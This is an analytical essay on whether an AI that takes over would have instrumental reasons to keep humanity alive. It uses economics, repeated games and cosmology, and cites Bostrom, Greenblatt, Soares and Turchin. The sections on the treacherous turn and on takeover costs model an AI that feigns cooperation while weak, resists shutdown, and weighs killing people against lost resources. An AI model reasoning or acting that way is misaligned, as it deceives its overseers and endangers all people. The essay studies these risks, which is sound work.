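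In May 1999 the Assembly allowed the two laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001). The research was still unfinished in 2002, and the Assembly authorised "further, temporary, retention", according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2002). In 2011 it put the decision off until 2014, as MyJoyOnline reported, and in 2016 it postponed the discussion to 2019. In its latest decision, in 2024, the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for research and planned a review for 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The virus still exists almost 33 years after the first deadline for destroying it.

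Some of the research reasons for keeping live virus did run out. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) explains that by 2018 most of WHO's advisers thought new vaccines no longer required live virus beyond the studies already under way, and that they were divided over diagnostic tests. Most still wanted live virus for developing further drugs, even though American regulators had just approved tecovirimat, the first drug against smallpox, and they thought it prudent to have a second drug that worked differently. WHO reported that before the 2024 decision, the advisers concluded that developing more drugs would not be a short-term task.

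New reasons to keep the smallpox virus also appeared. Researchers learned how to build related viruses from scratch, and The Scientist reported that an American health official told reporters this made existing countermeasures less certain to work. Outbreaks of mpox, a related disease, gave smallpox research another use. As individual reasons expired, others replaced them quickly enough to save the virus each time.

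For the cattle disease rinderpest, by contrast, genome sequences have largely replaced the virus samples. International agencies have been sequencing the remaining samples and then destroying them. When Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2022) reviewed this work in *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication*, 14 known institutions still held some.

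Smallpox has survived partly for reasons that might not apply to humanity. The member states wanted consensus before destroying the virus, so their disagreement preserved it, and it takes up very little space. People study it mainly to defend themselves against it, a reason that lasts only as long as the danger. A successor might similarly study humans for as long as they threatened it. Even then, it might keep only a few of them in confinement, as the two laboratories do with the virus.

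### Why gains from trade are not a living

The argument for keeping human workers often starts from comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Suppose that in an hour a successor can make 1,000 units of wire or 1,000 units of glass, while a person can make 1 unit of wire or 4 units of glass. The successor is much better at both. If the person makes 4 units of glass and trades them for 2 units of wire, she gets twice the wire she could have made herself. The successor also gains, because making that glass itself would have meant giving up 4 units of wire. Both sides can gain from trade as long as their relative abilities differ, however far ahead the successor is.

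Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that she can live on what she earns. The successor will never pay more than 4 units of wire for her hour's glass, since it could make the glass itself for that. If an hour's worth of food, warmth and space costs 5 units, she will starve. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after the automobile arrived, but the work of many was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

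The principle also compares trade only with no trade. If the successor could make 50 units of wire an hour on the land that supports her, it would gain 50 by taking the land and only 2 by trading with her. European settlers in the Americas could have profited from peaceful trade with the people who already lived there, but they often took the land instead. A large, rich successor might have little need for her land, but that would not give it a reason to leave her there.

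### A world where computers can do every job

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what human labour would be worth in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do all valuable work with computers. In his model, each task takes a certain amount of either human labour or computation. He assumes that every task can eventually be done with a finite amount of computation, and that the total supply of computation grows without limit.

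Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. He suggests it may include producing energy, advancing science and maintaining infrastructure. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or design.

In the model, computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work because the number of people is fixed. If only people produced energy, for example, everything else would outgrow the energy supply. Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage doesn't require computers to leave any of this work entirely to people. Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is large enough, it makes both goods, and its own costs set their relative price.

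If all work is a bottleneck, total output in the long run is

A × (Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s))

Q is the supply of computation, and A is the output that each unit of it produces. H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and CEU(s) is the computation needed to replace one of them in the most demanding task that skill allows. People add to output as if they were extra computers. Each is paid A × CEU(s), the value of the computation they save, so wages stay above zero but stop growing with the economy. Some supplementary work may be left to people, but it pays less than this, because otherwise automating it would be profitable.

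Labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo concludes that "we would not be missed", citing estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion people at 10¹⁸ each would then contribute less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading the paper as a formal version of the argument that an AGI would want to keep humans around. On this argument, even a vastly superior AGI has limited resources, so it could gain by leaving some jobs to humans. The model supports this for the value of an hour's work, but whether the worker survives depends on what it takes to keep her alive.

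Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. He imagines some workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing what they produced before. In a competitive economy this move cannot raise total output, so the workers must already earn at least as much outside the zone as they would produce inside it. But the proof assumes that labour and computation are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that if production also needs scarce land or energy, the zone has to compete for them with the AGI economy, and wages could fall.

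Energy shows how this might happen. Suppose a field receives 10,000 watts of sunlight on average and crops turn 1 per cent of it into food, giving 100 watts, about what one person needs. Solar panels that captured 20 per cent would produce 2,000 watts from the same field. If a machine can do the person's work on less than 2,000 watts, and the machine is cheap enough, the field's owner would do better to replace her. Her labour would still have some value, but not enough to pay for the field that feeds her.

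Restrepo expects AGI to limit such losses by expanding the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, people's combined income from wages and rent would still rise, because they own the land as well as their labour. This is reassuring only if AGI works within human law. A successor that can decide whether humanity survives can also decide whether humans own anything. It could take their land and close the zone, and results about competitive markets don't rule that out.

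An AI successor's economy would also have different customers. Restrepo suggests that hospitality and live performance may remain human work, but they are valuable because people enjoy them, and a successor that wanted only squiggles would have no use for either.

### How far AI still depends on human work

For now, AI needs people. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models could complete some software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published the same month, estimated that the company's agents had completed without help 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them. Staff had to help with the rest or do them themselves.

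This dependence is shrinking fast. METR's figure was about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, a working year, in under two years.

Both measurements concern work at a computer. But AI also needs electricity, chips, cooling equipment and spare parts, and people still operate the mines, ships, factories and power stations that supply them. An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its power supply. While this dependence lasts, it may be the strongest instrumental reason to preserve humanity, because it doesn't require the AI to believe anything speculative.

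An AI could also need human labour until automation was almost complete. Suppose keeping its hardware running takes 1,000 essential steps and machines can do 990 of them. The AI still needs the people who do the other ten. But it might need only those workers and the people who support them, and it would have a strong incentive to automate those steps next.

Judging by Restrepo's account of the transition, this could happen suddenly. If computing power is the limiting factor, computers take over tasks gradually and wages change smoothly. If the limiting factor is knowing how to automate a task, computers take it over as soon as somebody works out how. Workers who can do the last unautomated task may earn a large premium because they are scarce, then lose it all at once when machines learn the task. The technicians who keep an AI's last unautomated chip factory running could likewise be most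 valuable to it just before it learns to replace them.

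## Reputation, retaliation and other agents

People who run an AI's chip factory can refuse to keep running it, and people who can switch the AI off can punish it for harming them. These powers give the AI a reason to treat humans well, but only while it is weak enough for humans to threaten. Once it is secure, any similar reason has to come from other agents. The letters to a future AI suggest rival AIs, alien civilisations, and the more advanced AIs that the successor will one day build.

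### What humans could do in return

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book, describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to strike without warning. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The AI's makers might take years of good behaviour as proof that it was safe, when it behaved well only because it was weak.

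Suppose an AI gets 90 units of what it values by living peacefully with humans, 100 if it seizes control, and nothing if it tries and they shut it down. Attacking is better than peace only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent, and even then it may wait. If the chance is 92 per cent today and will be 99 per cent next year, waiting a year raises the expected result of an attack from 92 units to 99. Humans would therefore see the AI continue to behave well after an attack first became worthwhile.

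The threat of shutdown may not restrain even a weak AI. Bostrom points out that an AI might not mind being shut down if it expected its programmers to build another with similar goals. It might even malfunction in some reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it would trust the next system more.

*Treacherous Turn*, a page on the Alignment Forum, attributes the change in an AI's incentives to two abilities it may gain: taking what it wants by force, and stopping its operators from shutting it down or changing its goals. Until then, it gets more from trade and from seeming friendly.

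Humans' power to retaliate can also endanger them, because it gives the AI a motive to disarm or kill them first. Turchin estimates that for a young AI, being turned off would be a billion times worse than going without human atoms. He argues that a war would only increase human resistance, and that the AI could protect itself better by becoming indestructible. He also thinks the AI would stop needing human workers and become immune to human weapons at about the same time. If he is right, there would be hardly any period in which the AI could benefit from killing people out of fear, but after that it would no longer have to please them either.

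### When a threat can keep the peace

The standard model of cooperation under threat is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. One player's payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1 instead of 3. If they expect to play again, each can threaten to defect for ever after the other's first defection. Let T be the temptation to defect (5), R the reward for mutual cooperation (3) and P the payoff when both defect (1). Let δ be the weight a player gives the next round relative to the present one. Cooperating for ever is worth R/(1 − δ), while defecting now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

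δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. If δ is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7.

The weight δ depends on the player's patience and on the chance of another round. Even a perfectly patient successor would defect in this game if it thought that chance was only 40 per cent.

Cooperation unravels if both players know which round is the last. In the tenth of ten rounds, neither player has future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Since they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, discusses this result as the Chainstore Paradox. The result also holds if the players can foresee a round after which another is very unlikely.

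If the players never know that a round is the last, and another always remains likely enough, the unravelling cannot start and cooperation can survive. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because mutual defection is also stable when neither player gains by cooperating alone. The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that repetition with no known end makes many different outcomes stable. A stable arrangement among powerful agents could therefore include sparing humans or ignoring what happens to them.

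Humans cannot enforce such an arrangement on a secure successor, because they could not withhold cooperation in the next round if it had killed them. Someone else would have to learn what the successor had done and treat it worse as a result, though they would not need to care about justice. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, study a long-run player who faces a series of others, each of whom does what is best for themselves at the time. A trader who expected to meet the successor only once would have no reason to punish it for its past, but would refuse to deal if that past suggested that it would cheat.

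### Rival AIs

According to the 2023 letter, other AIs that valued property rights might be wary of trading with a successor that killed everyone and took their possessions.

Rival AIs would be well placed to enforce a rule against killing humanity. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) note that the threat of exclusion is powerful in small groups, where members can observe one another's actions accurately, and that large groups have less information about past behaviour. If a handful of AIs shared Earth, none could hide the deaths of eight billion people from the others.

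Concern for its reputation might also lead a successor to protect more people than most other instrumental reasons would. A successor that wanted to study humans could keep just a few thousand, but one that wanted to be known for respecting property would have to leave all the owners alone.

The reputational reason to preserve humanity would end if one AI defeated the rest or no longer gained anything from trading with them. It would weaken if the AIs learned to inspect one another's code, because they would have better evidence of a partner's intentions than its treatment of humans.

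A merger could also end this instrumental reason to preserve humanity, because the merged AI would have no partners left to reassure. Turchin suggests that AIs that all choose to cooperate could unite into one, with each AI's goals weighted by the resources it brought. If one of them cared about humans for their own sake, the merged AI would too, to some extent, and so would have a final reason to preserve them. An AI that brought a thousandth of the resources would give its goals a thousandth of the weight, which might be plenty for humanity. This depends on the stronger AIs choosing to merge on those terms when they might be able to win a war.

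### Alien civilisations

A successor with no rivals left on Earth might still meet some in space. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate when expanding civilisations would meet each other. They assume that life must pass through several very unlikely "hard steps" to become advanced, so the chance that it has done so by time t is proportional to tⁿ, with 6 as their middle estimate for n. Most advanced life should then appear long after today, which makes humans surprisingly early. They explain this by proposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. On their account, humans see no expanding civilisations because they spread at a large fraction of the speed of light, so any close enough to see would probably have arrived already.

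If civilisations spread at half the speed of light and n is 6, the middle half of the model's estimates for when Earth's descendants would meet another civilisation runs from about 490 million to 2.2 billion years from now. If they spread at three-quarters of the speed of light and n is 12, the range is about 190 million to 880 million years. *Grabby Aliens*, the project's website, puts the number of such civilisations at roughly one per million galaxies. On the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, Robin Hanson predicts that they will form a community in which each hears of or even meets thousands of others. A bad reputation could be very damaging in such a community. But the model includes no assumptions about what happens after civilisations meet, and Hanson and colleagues allow that the civilisations might fight or keep peaceful borders.

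These estimates depend heavily on how one reasons from the fact that humans exist. In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Cook (2022) reworked them under two common assumptions. The first favours theories with more observers like us, and makes it almost certain that the part of the universe humans could still affect contains many expanding civilisations. The second treats us as a random draw from all observers in intelligent civilisations, and gives about 85 per cent confidence that this region contains none. The second result reverses if it is certain that planets around stars that outlive the sun can support advanced life. In two scenarios that Cook describes in detail, the median times before light from another expanding civilisation reaches Earth are about 1.5 billion and 20 billion years.

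The hard steps are also in dispute. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) proposes that there may not have been any. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets*, the paper's lead author, Dan Mills, said that the transitions leading to humans may not have been unlikely in the time available. If so, the case for Hanson's dates would be much weaker, though aliens might be more common. The astronomer David Kipping objected that the number of steps need not be the same on every planet. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson replied that even if life can take many paths, one number of steps is probably far more likely than the others.

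Even if any successor that lasts long enough is certain to meet another agent, it might collapse first. If its risk of collapse is one in a billion each year, it has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years. If the yearly risk is one in 100 million, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. A successor that fragile would have little reason to prepare for the meeting.

Searching could end this reason as well. The accelerating expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel, so a successor might eventually explore nearly everything within reach. Suppose it starts with a 15 per cent credence that there is exactly one other civilisation, equally likely to be anywhere in the reachable region. After searching 90 per cent of the region and finding nothing, its credence should fall to about 1.7 per cent.

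Telescopes might not be enough for such a survey. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through space without visibly changing it, so the lack of a visible frontier is weak evidence that nobody is there. It recommends looking for faint signs of technology and for alien artefacts, perhaps on the Moon. A successor would have to visit many places to be confident they were empty, and it might still overlook a small probe.

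Aliens could also be here already, watching the Earth without interfering, as the "zoo hypothesis" proposes. Turchin puts the probability of this below 1 per cent, but warns the AI that they might punish it for destroying what they had chosen to leave alone. Like possible simulators, they would matter to the successor immediately, and it might never be able to rule them out.

### The successor's own successors

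Some of the agents a successor has to worry about may be its own creations. The 2023 letter points out that the speed of light would limit a successor's control over distant agents, whose goals might drift from its own. A custom of sparing one's makers would help protect the successor from these agents.

Economists have studied how such a custom could hold among people who come and go. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argues that workers with finite careers cooperate more if their organisation lasts indefinitely. It can even be best to give the hardest tasks to the youngest workers, who benefit later when others have taken their place. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proves a folk theorem for this setting, showing that almost any mutually beneficial outcome is sustainable if the players live and overlap for long enough.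 *Dynastic Repeated Games* applies a similar approach to firms, political parties and feuding families, which outlast their members.

Now suppose that each AI builds a more powerful one, which could gain 1 unit by destroying its maker. Being spared by the AI it builds is worth 4 units to each AI. The custom is that an AI spares its maker unless that maker destroyed its own. Each AI has a good reason to comply if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 4 chance that it will build an AI able to destroy it. The punishment is credible because the AI that carries it out gains 1 unit.

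This custom would unravel if the generations knew which would be last, as cooperation does in other games with a known end. The last AI would have no creation to fear, so it would destroy its maker. Foreseeing this, the maker would gain nothing by sparing the AI that made it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the first AI and the humans who built it. If physics limited how capable an AI could be, and every generation could calculate when that limit would be reached, the custom might never start.

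Kandori's condition about overlap is also demanding. An AI that shuts down as soon as its replacement is ready never runs alongside it, so it doesn't need the replacement to spare it. If the replacement has the same goals, the older AI may not mind shutting down. The successor might also learn to build AIs that reliably keep its goals, in which case a custom of sparing makers would be of no use to it.

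The younger AIs would also need to know what had happened. Lagunoff and Matsui (2001), in *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games*, study players who did not witness what happened before they joined, so memory and communication matter. A successor that had killed everyone could tell its creations that humans had died in a nuclear war. It would control most of what they learned about the past, although a clever enough creation might work out the truth.

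Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000), in *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations*, argue that if beliefs are rational, any later generation in the same situation as the first must do as well as the first did. This raises a more basic doubt about precedents, because it is then hard to see why an AI should give anything up to begin a custom. If a custom can begin with any generation, the successor could kill humans, announce that AIs must spare their makers from now on, and be the first to benefit. Its own creation could then kill it and restart the custom in the same way, so the custom would not protect anybody.

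Even a durable custom might not protect humans. Humans made the first AI, but the first AI would make the second, so a rule that protects only makers would let the second AI kill humans. Humans would need a rule that protected every earlier generation, and each new AI would then have more ancestors to provide for than the last.

### Whether anyone would care about humans

All these reasons assume that other agents would judge a successor by how it treated humans. People trade with strangers who eat meat because they don't expect meat-eaters to cheat on contracts. AIs might similarly keep their promises to one another and regard humans as irrelevant.

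Turchin compares the successor to a person whose character shows in how they treat pets, children and employees. He adds that an AI owes its existence to humans, so killing them would mean accepting a benefit and refusing to return it. That might well worry a potential partner, but people built the AI for their own purposes, and it promised them nothing before it existed.

If a successor killed its makers, the damage to its reputation would depend on how much more likely untrustworthy AIs are to do this than trustworthy ones. Suppose a potential partner thinks half of all AIs are trustworthy. If 90 per cent of trustworthy AIs spare their makers and only 30 per cent of the others do, learning that a successor killed its makers should lower the partner's confidence in it from 50 to 12.5 per cent. If the figures are 60 and 50 per cent, the partner's confidence should fall only to about 44 per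 cent.

If every AI spared humans just to look trustworthy, sparing them would reveal nothing about any particular AI. But killing humans could then damage a successor's reputation even more, because the successor would stand out from every other AI.

A better reason for other agents to care is that they might be destroyed next. An AI that is unsure whether it will always be among the strongest has an interest in a rule that the strong do not destroy the weak. It could instead support a rule that protects only AIs, which would be easier to keep. But AIs may differ from one another as much as the first AI differs from humans, and a weak AI might not trust the strong to include it among those protected. Its interest in the broader rule would weaken if it became clear which agents would remain the strongest.

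Some agents might prefer a successor that had killed its makers, either because they had killed their own makers or because they feared that surviving humans would build another rival. Others might value humans enough to trade for them. Turchin suggests that an AI could keep some people to trade with aliens or sell to a benevolent AI. He thinks torturing them would ruin the trade, though he admits that an AI might torture them to blackmail someone benevolent. A successor that kept humans for sale would need only a few, and would keep them only until it found a buyer or stopped looking for one.

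Suppose keeping humans uses up 1 unit, and a bad reputation with an alien civilisation would lose the successor 1,000. Suppose also that there is a 15 per cent chance that such a civilisation exists, and that it would be 2 percentage points more likely to impose this loss for killing humans than for sparing them. Sparing humans then gains the successor 3 units on average, which is more than the 1 unit it uses. If the successor searches for such civilisations and finds none, the 15 per cent will fall. Once it reaches 1.7 per cent, sparing humans gains only about a third of a unit, and the reason has expired. That search could take many billions of years. If the successor did meet a civilisation that cared about humans, it would have a reason to preserve them for as long as it had something to lose by offending that civilisation.

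## Whether low costs and many small reasons add up to lasting protection

If sparing humans used up a millionth of a unit instead of a whole one, even a very small chance of meeting aliens who cared about humans would justify it. Turchin relies on this reasoning when he claims that an AI's small use for living humans will always exceed its small use for their atoms.

Turchin bases his estimate of what the atoms are worth on the International Space Station, which weighs about 300 tons and holds six people, or 50 tons per person. He expects an AI to manage with 10 tons per person, so all of humanity would need about 100 billion tons. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much, and he assumes it makes up half of the easily reached solid material in the inner solar system. Keeping everyone alive would therefore use less than one part in 100 billion of that material, or about four parts in 100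 billion at 50 tons per person.

The estimate assumes that people leave the Earth, which the AI can then use. It also counts only material. Turchin mentions time, energy and computation, but he expects a superintelligence to find these trivial too. He allows that a young AI might value human bodies more, as a handy source of fuel and carbon.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors. People still living on Earth would need it to leave a gap for sunlight, which would lose it about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sun's output. That is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send the money unless he wants to. A successor with no reason to keep humans would likewise close the gap, because the extra energy would get it slightly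 more of everything it wanted.

### The price of delay

Sparing humans would probably also slow the successor down. The quickest way to launch its first space probes might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would make the planet uninhabitable. Each year of delay would put three galaxies out of its reach, or about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, according to the calculation by Ord that Matolcsi cites.

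This fraction applies to a vastly larger total than Turchin's, though it looks just as harmless. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, the successor loses nearly 10,000 stars for every second it waits. It would lose no more by letting humans keep the sun forever than by waiting about a ten-thousandth of a second. Almost all of its loss from sparing humanity therefore comes from the delay, which Turchin's estimate leaves out.

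In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. A one-month delay would put a quarter of a galaxy out of the AI's reach, or one part in 60 billion of what it could otherwise reach. There might be no delay if the AI needed time to think before launching anything, or if it could build its factories on Mars, as Matolcsi suggests. Turchin adds that Earth's gravity makes it a worse place to mine than the asteroid belt, though Earth has about as much mass as all the other rocky planets combined.

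A year's delay would lose the successor more if other civilisations were expanding towards it and claiming whatever it was slow to reach. Matolcsi's upper limit of one part in 100 million a year allows for this, because he reasons that those civilisations must be at least 100 million light-years away, or they would already be here. If they were on every side, the loss could be about three times his limit, because volume shrinks with the cube of the radius, but it would still be a very small share of the total.

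Greenblatt describes two kinds of AI for which a short delay would matter much more: an impatient AI and an AI in a race. If an impatient AI valued each year 0.001 per cent less than the year before, a month's delay would lose it nearly a millionth of the future's value, about 50,000 times more than the lost galaxies do. In a race, if two rival AIs double their industry every month and one pauses for three days to move people to safety, the other's industry will then be about 7 per cent larger, which might decide a war. So although rivals who care about reputation can protect humans, a race gives an AI much more to lose by protecting them.

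### The risk that humans build a rival

The successor also has to consider what people might do if it leaves them alone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that killing everyone sounds much easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop them from ever building another superintelligence. A commenter replied that several AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with the people themselves. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people use power equal to roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

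The guards would therefore need few resources, but they might fail. Christiano, in another comment, thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources and face less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from humans. But if serious trouble meant losing everything, a one in a billion risk would be as bad on average as a five-year delay. For a patient successor with no rivals, this risk could outweigh everything else it gave up by sparing people.

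People might also resist the takeover. John Clark Levin, who disagrees with some of Greenblatt's analysis, thinks people are unlikely to die passively as a by-product of rapid industrial growth, because they would fight back unless they lost all their power almost instantly. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. If he is right, much of what an AI would gain by killing people depends on how dangerous they are during the takeover rather than on the usefulness of their atoms.

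### Whether an indifferent AI would spare a tiny share

Soares wrote his essay to explain why an AI that was completely indifferent to humans would kill them. He points out that it could harvest both the sun and the Earth's plants and animals. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning the biosphere would give the AI about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area.

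Christiano objected that Soares should have quantified what an AI would gain by killing humans. He guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. With a gain that small, he argued, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether the AI killed them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on respecting gods they don't believe in and on treating fictional characters well.

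Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation rather than keep actual humans. He also found it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He treated this as a separate question because his essay was about an AI with no such motive. Greenblatt answered that such buyers were plausible enough that an AI should keep people alive if doing so took very few resources.

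They disagree less than it seems, because Greenblatt accepts in his later notes that an all-powerful AI with no motive to keep humans alive would kill them all, probably as a by-product of its industry. But he puts the chance that it would have at least a small motive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20 per cent. Allowing for other dangers, such as a violent takeover, he estimates that a takeover by a misaligned AI would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time and would kill half of all people on average. These figures overstate the protection that instrumental reasons alone give, because his small motives include slight kindness, which is a final reason.

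Greenblatt's argument applies to an AI that sets aside a small share of its resources for minor interests, as many people do. A successor that wants only squiggles has no minor interests, so it will weigh what humans give it against the stars it loses by sparing them. A month's delay loses it 25 billion stars, and jobs such as garbage sorting, which Turchin suggests for humans, would not make up for that. But the delay would be worthwhile if keeping humans raised the chance that its whole plan succeeded by more than one in 60 billion. Losing only a tiny share of the available stars therefore helps most with reasons whose value grows with how much the successor stands to gain, such as insurance against a disaster that would destroy everything it had.

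A successor with only a weak reason to preserve humanity will also choose the way that takes the fewest resources. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, while keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth. An AI could also boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter. Or it might never act on a weak reason. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny aims that take few resources and are unrelated to their other work, though he thinks an AI in the middle of a vast industrial project might be better at it.

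### Which falls faster, the cost or the benefit

For an AI successor, most of the disadvantages of preserving humanity come early, when it still has to win control, people might switch it off, and each delay in launching its probes puts more galaxies out of reach. Once the probes are on their way and no human project could threaten it, the people on Earth take up only a small part of one solar system.

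A successor is also most uncertain when it is young, so the reasons that depend on uncertainty are strongest when preserving humanity would require the greatest sacrifice. The most dangerous time for humans may come slightly later, when machines have taken over the last essential human jobs but the first space probes have not yet left. The successor would no longer need human workers, and would have the most to gain from turning the Earth into a factory. If its remaining reasons were too weak to protect people then, people would die, even though the same reasons might have been enough a century later.

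Turchin guesses that humans' possible uses are worth at least 1 per cent of everything an AI could have, which is 600 million times what the AI would lose from a month's delay. But after about 29 failed searches, each with an even chance of finding a use if one existed, the expected value of those uses would fall to about the loss from the delay. Humans would be better off if the successor launched its probes before it had finished searching.

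To see how the race between cost and benefit might go later on, suppose that the benefit of keeping humans for another century starts at 100 units and halves every century, while the cost starts at 10 units:

| How the cost changes | When the reason expires |
|---|---|
| Stays at 10 units | After about 330 years |
| Halves every two centuries | After about 660 years |
| Drops at once to a ten-billionth of a unit and stays there | After about 4,000 years |
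| Halves every century | Never |

If the benefit of preserving humanity halves every century, cutting the cost to a trillionth of the original benefit gives the AI a reason to preserve humanity for only 4,000 years, because 40 halvings shrink the benefit by a factor of a trillion. Any cost that stays above zero will eventually exceed a benefit that falls to zero. Turchin's claim therefore holds only if humans' usefulness falls no faster than the cost, or levels off above whatever cost remains.

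A low cost does little to prolong the protection humans get from a fading benefit, but it could make that protection last if even a very small part of the benefit is permanent. If the benefit settled at a billionth of a unit, it would protect nobody while the cost was 10 units, but it would protect humans indefinitely once the cost had fallen to a ten-billionth of a unit.

If a successor plans far ahead, the effort of killing everyone would not deter it for long. It would have to make that effort only once, and it could then use humanity's share of the sunlight for billions of years.

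### How yearly risks add up

Nobody can predict these costs and benefits in detail, so it helps to treat expiry as a matter of chance. Let h be the probability that the reasons for keeping humans fail in a given year, if they have held until then, and suppose humans die out when the reasons fail. The values of h below are only illustrations.

If h, the chance that humans die out in a given year, is always 0.1 per cent, humans have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and no chance of surviving for ever.

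Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asks how anything could last for ever if it might fail in any year. One of his examples is a risk that keeps shrinking by the same factor. If p is the chance of surviving the first period, and each later period carries b times as much risk as the one before, the chance of surviving for ever is

p^(1/(1 − b))

Suppose h starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every century. The chance of surviving the first century is about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰), and b is a half, so the chance of surviving for ever is 0.37², or about 13 per cent. This is the same as the chance of surviving two centuries at the original risk. If h fell smoothly instead of dropping once a century, the chance of surviving for ever would be just under a quarter.

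In general, humans have some chance of surviving forever only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review of human lifespans, states the same condition for anything that can fail. Statisticians sometimes call the share that never fails the "cure fraction".

| Yearly risk | Alive after 1,000 years | Alive after a million years | Alive for ever |
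|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 37% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 1%, halving every century | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 1% in the first year, then 1%/n in year n | 93% | 87% | 0% |
| 1% in the first year, then 1%/n² in year n | 98% | 98% | 98% |

A risk that falls in proportion to 1/n gives no lasting protection, because its total grows without limit. But for about the next 10⁸⁷ years, humans would be more likely to be alive under that risk than under the one that halves every century. For actual people, the risk in the first few centuries therefore matters more than whether the total is finite.

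It also matters whether the danger depends on how much time has passed or on how far the successor has developed. If it depends on development, a successor that developed faster would get through the dangerous stages sooner. If the 1 per cent risk halved every 50 years instead of every 100, the chance of surviving for ever would rise from 13 to 37 per cent. Faster development would not help humans if the risk from the successor never fell. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) makes a related argument about human technology. It finds that stagnation is not safe once a dangerous technology exists, and that the rate of growth that minimises the total risk is typically above zero.

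### Whether forty reasons are better than one

Turchin describes his arguments as independent, each with a small chance of being right but compelling together. They do not need to be independent when the successor decides what to do today, because their expected benefits add up either way. If 40 reasons have an average expected benefit of 0.05 units, they are worth 2 units together, which is enough to justify a loss of 1 unit even if the reasons are either all right or all wrong. However, if two reasons both involve rescue from the same disaster, that benefit counts only once, and the successor must also subtract the expected benefits of killing people.

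How long the protection lasts does depend on whether the reasons are independent. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each of the 40 has a 2 per cent chance of lasting for ever, and that any one of them would be enough to save humanity. If they are independent, the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. If a single discovery would end them all, it is only 2 per cent. If they form groups, and the reasons in each group fail together, the chance lies in between:

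| How the 40 reasons fail | Chance that at least one lasts |
|---|---|
| Each independently | 55% |
| In 10 independent groups | 18% |
| In 5 independent groups | 10% |
| All together | 2% |

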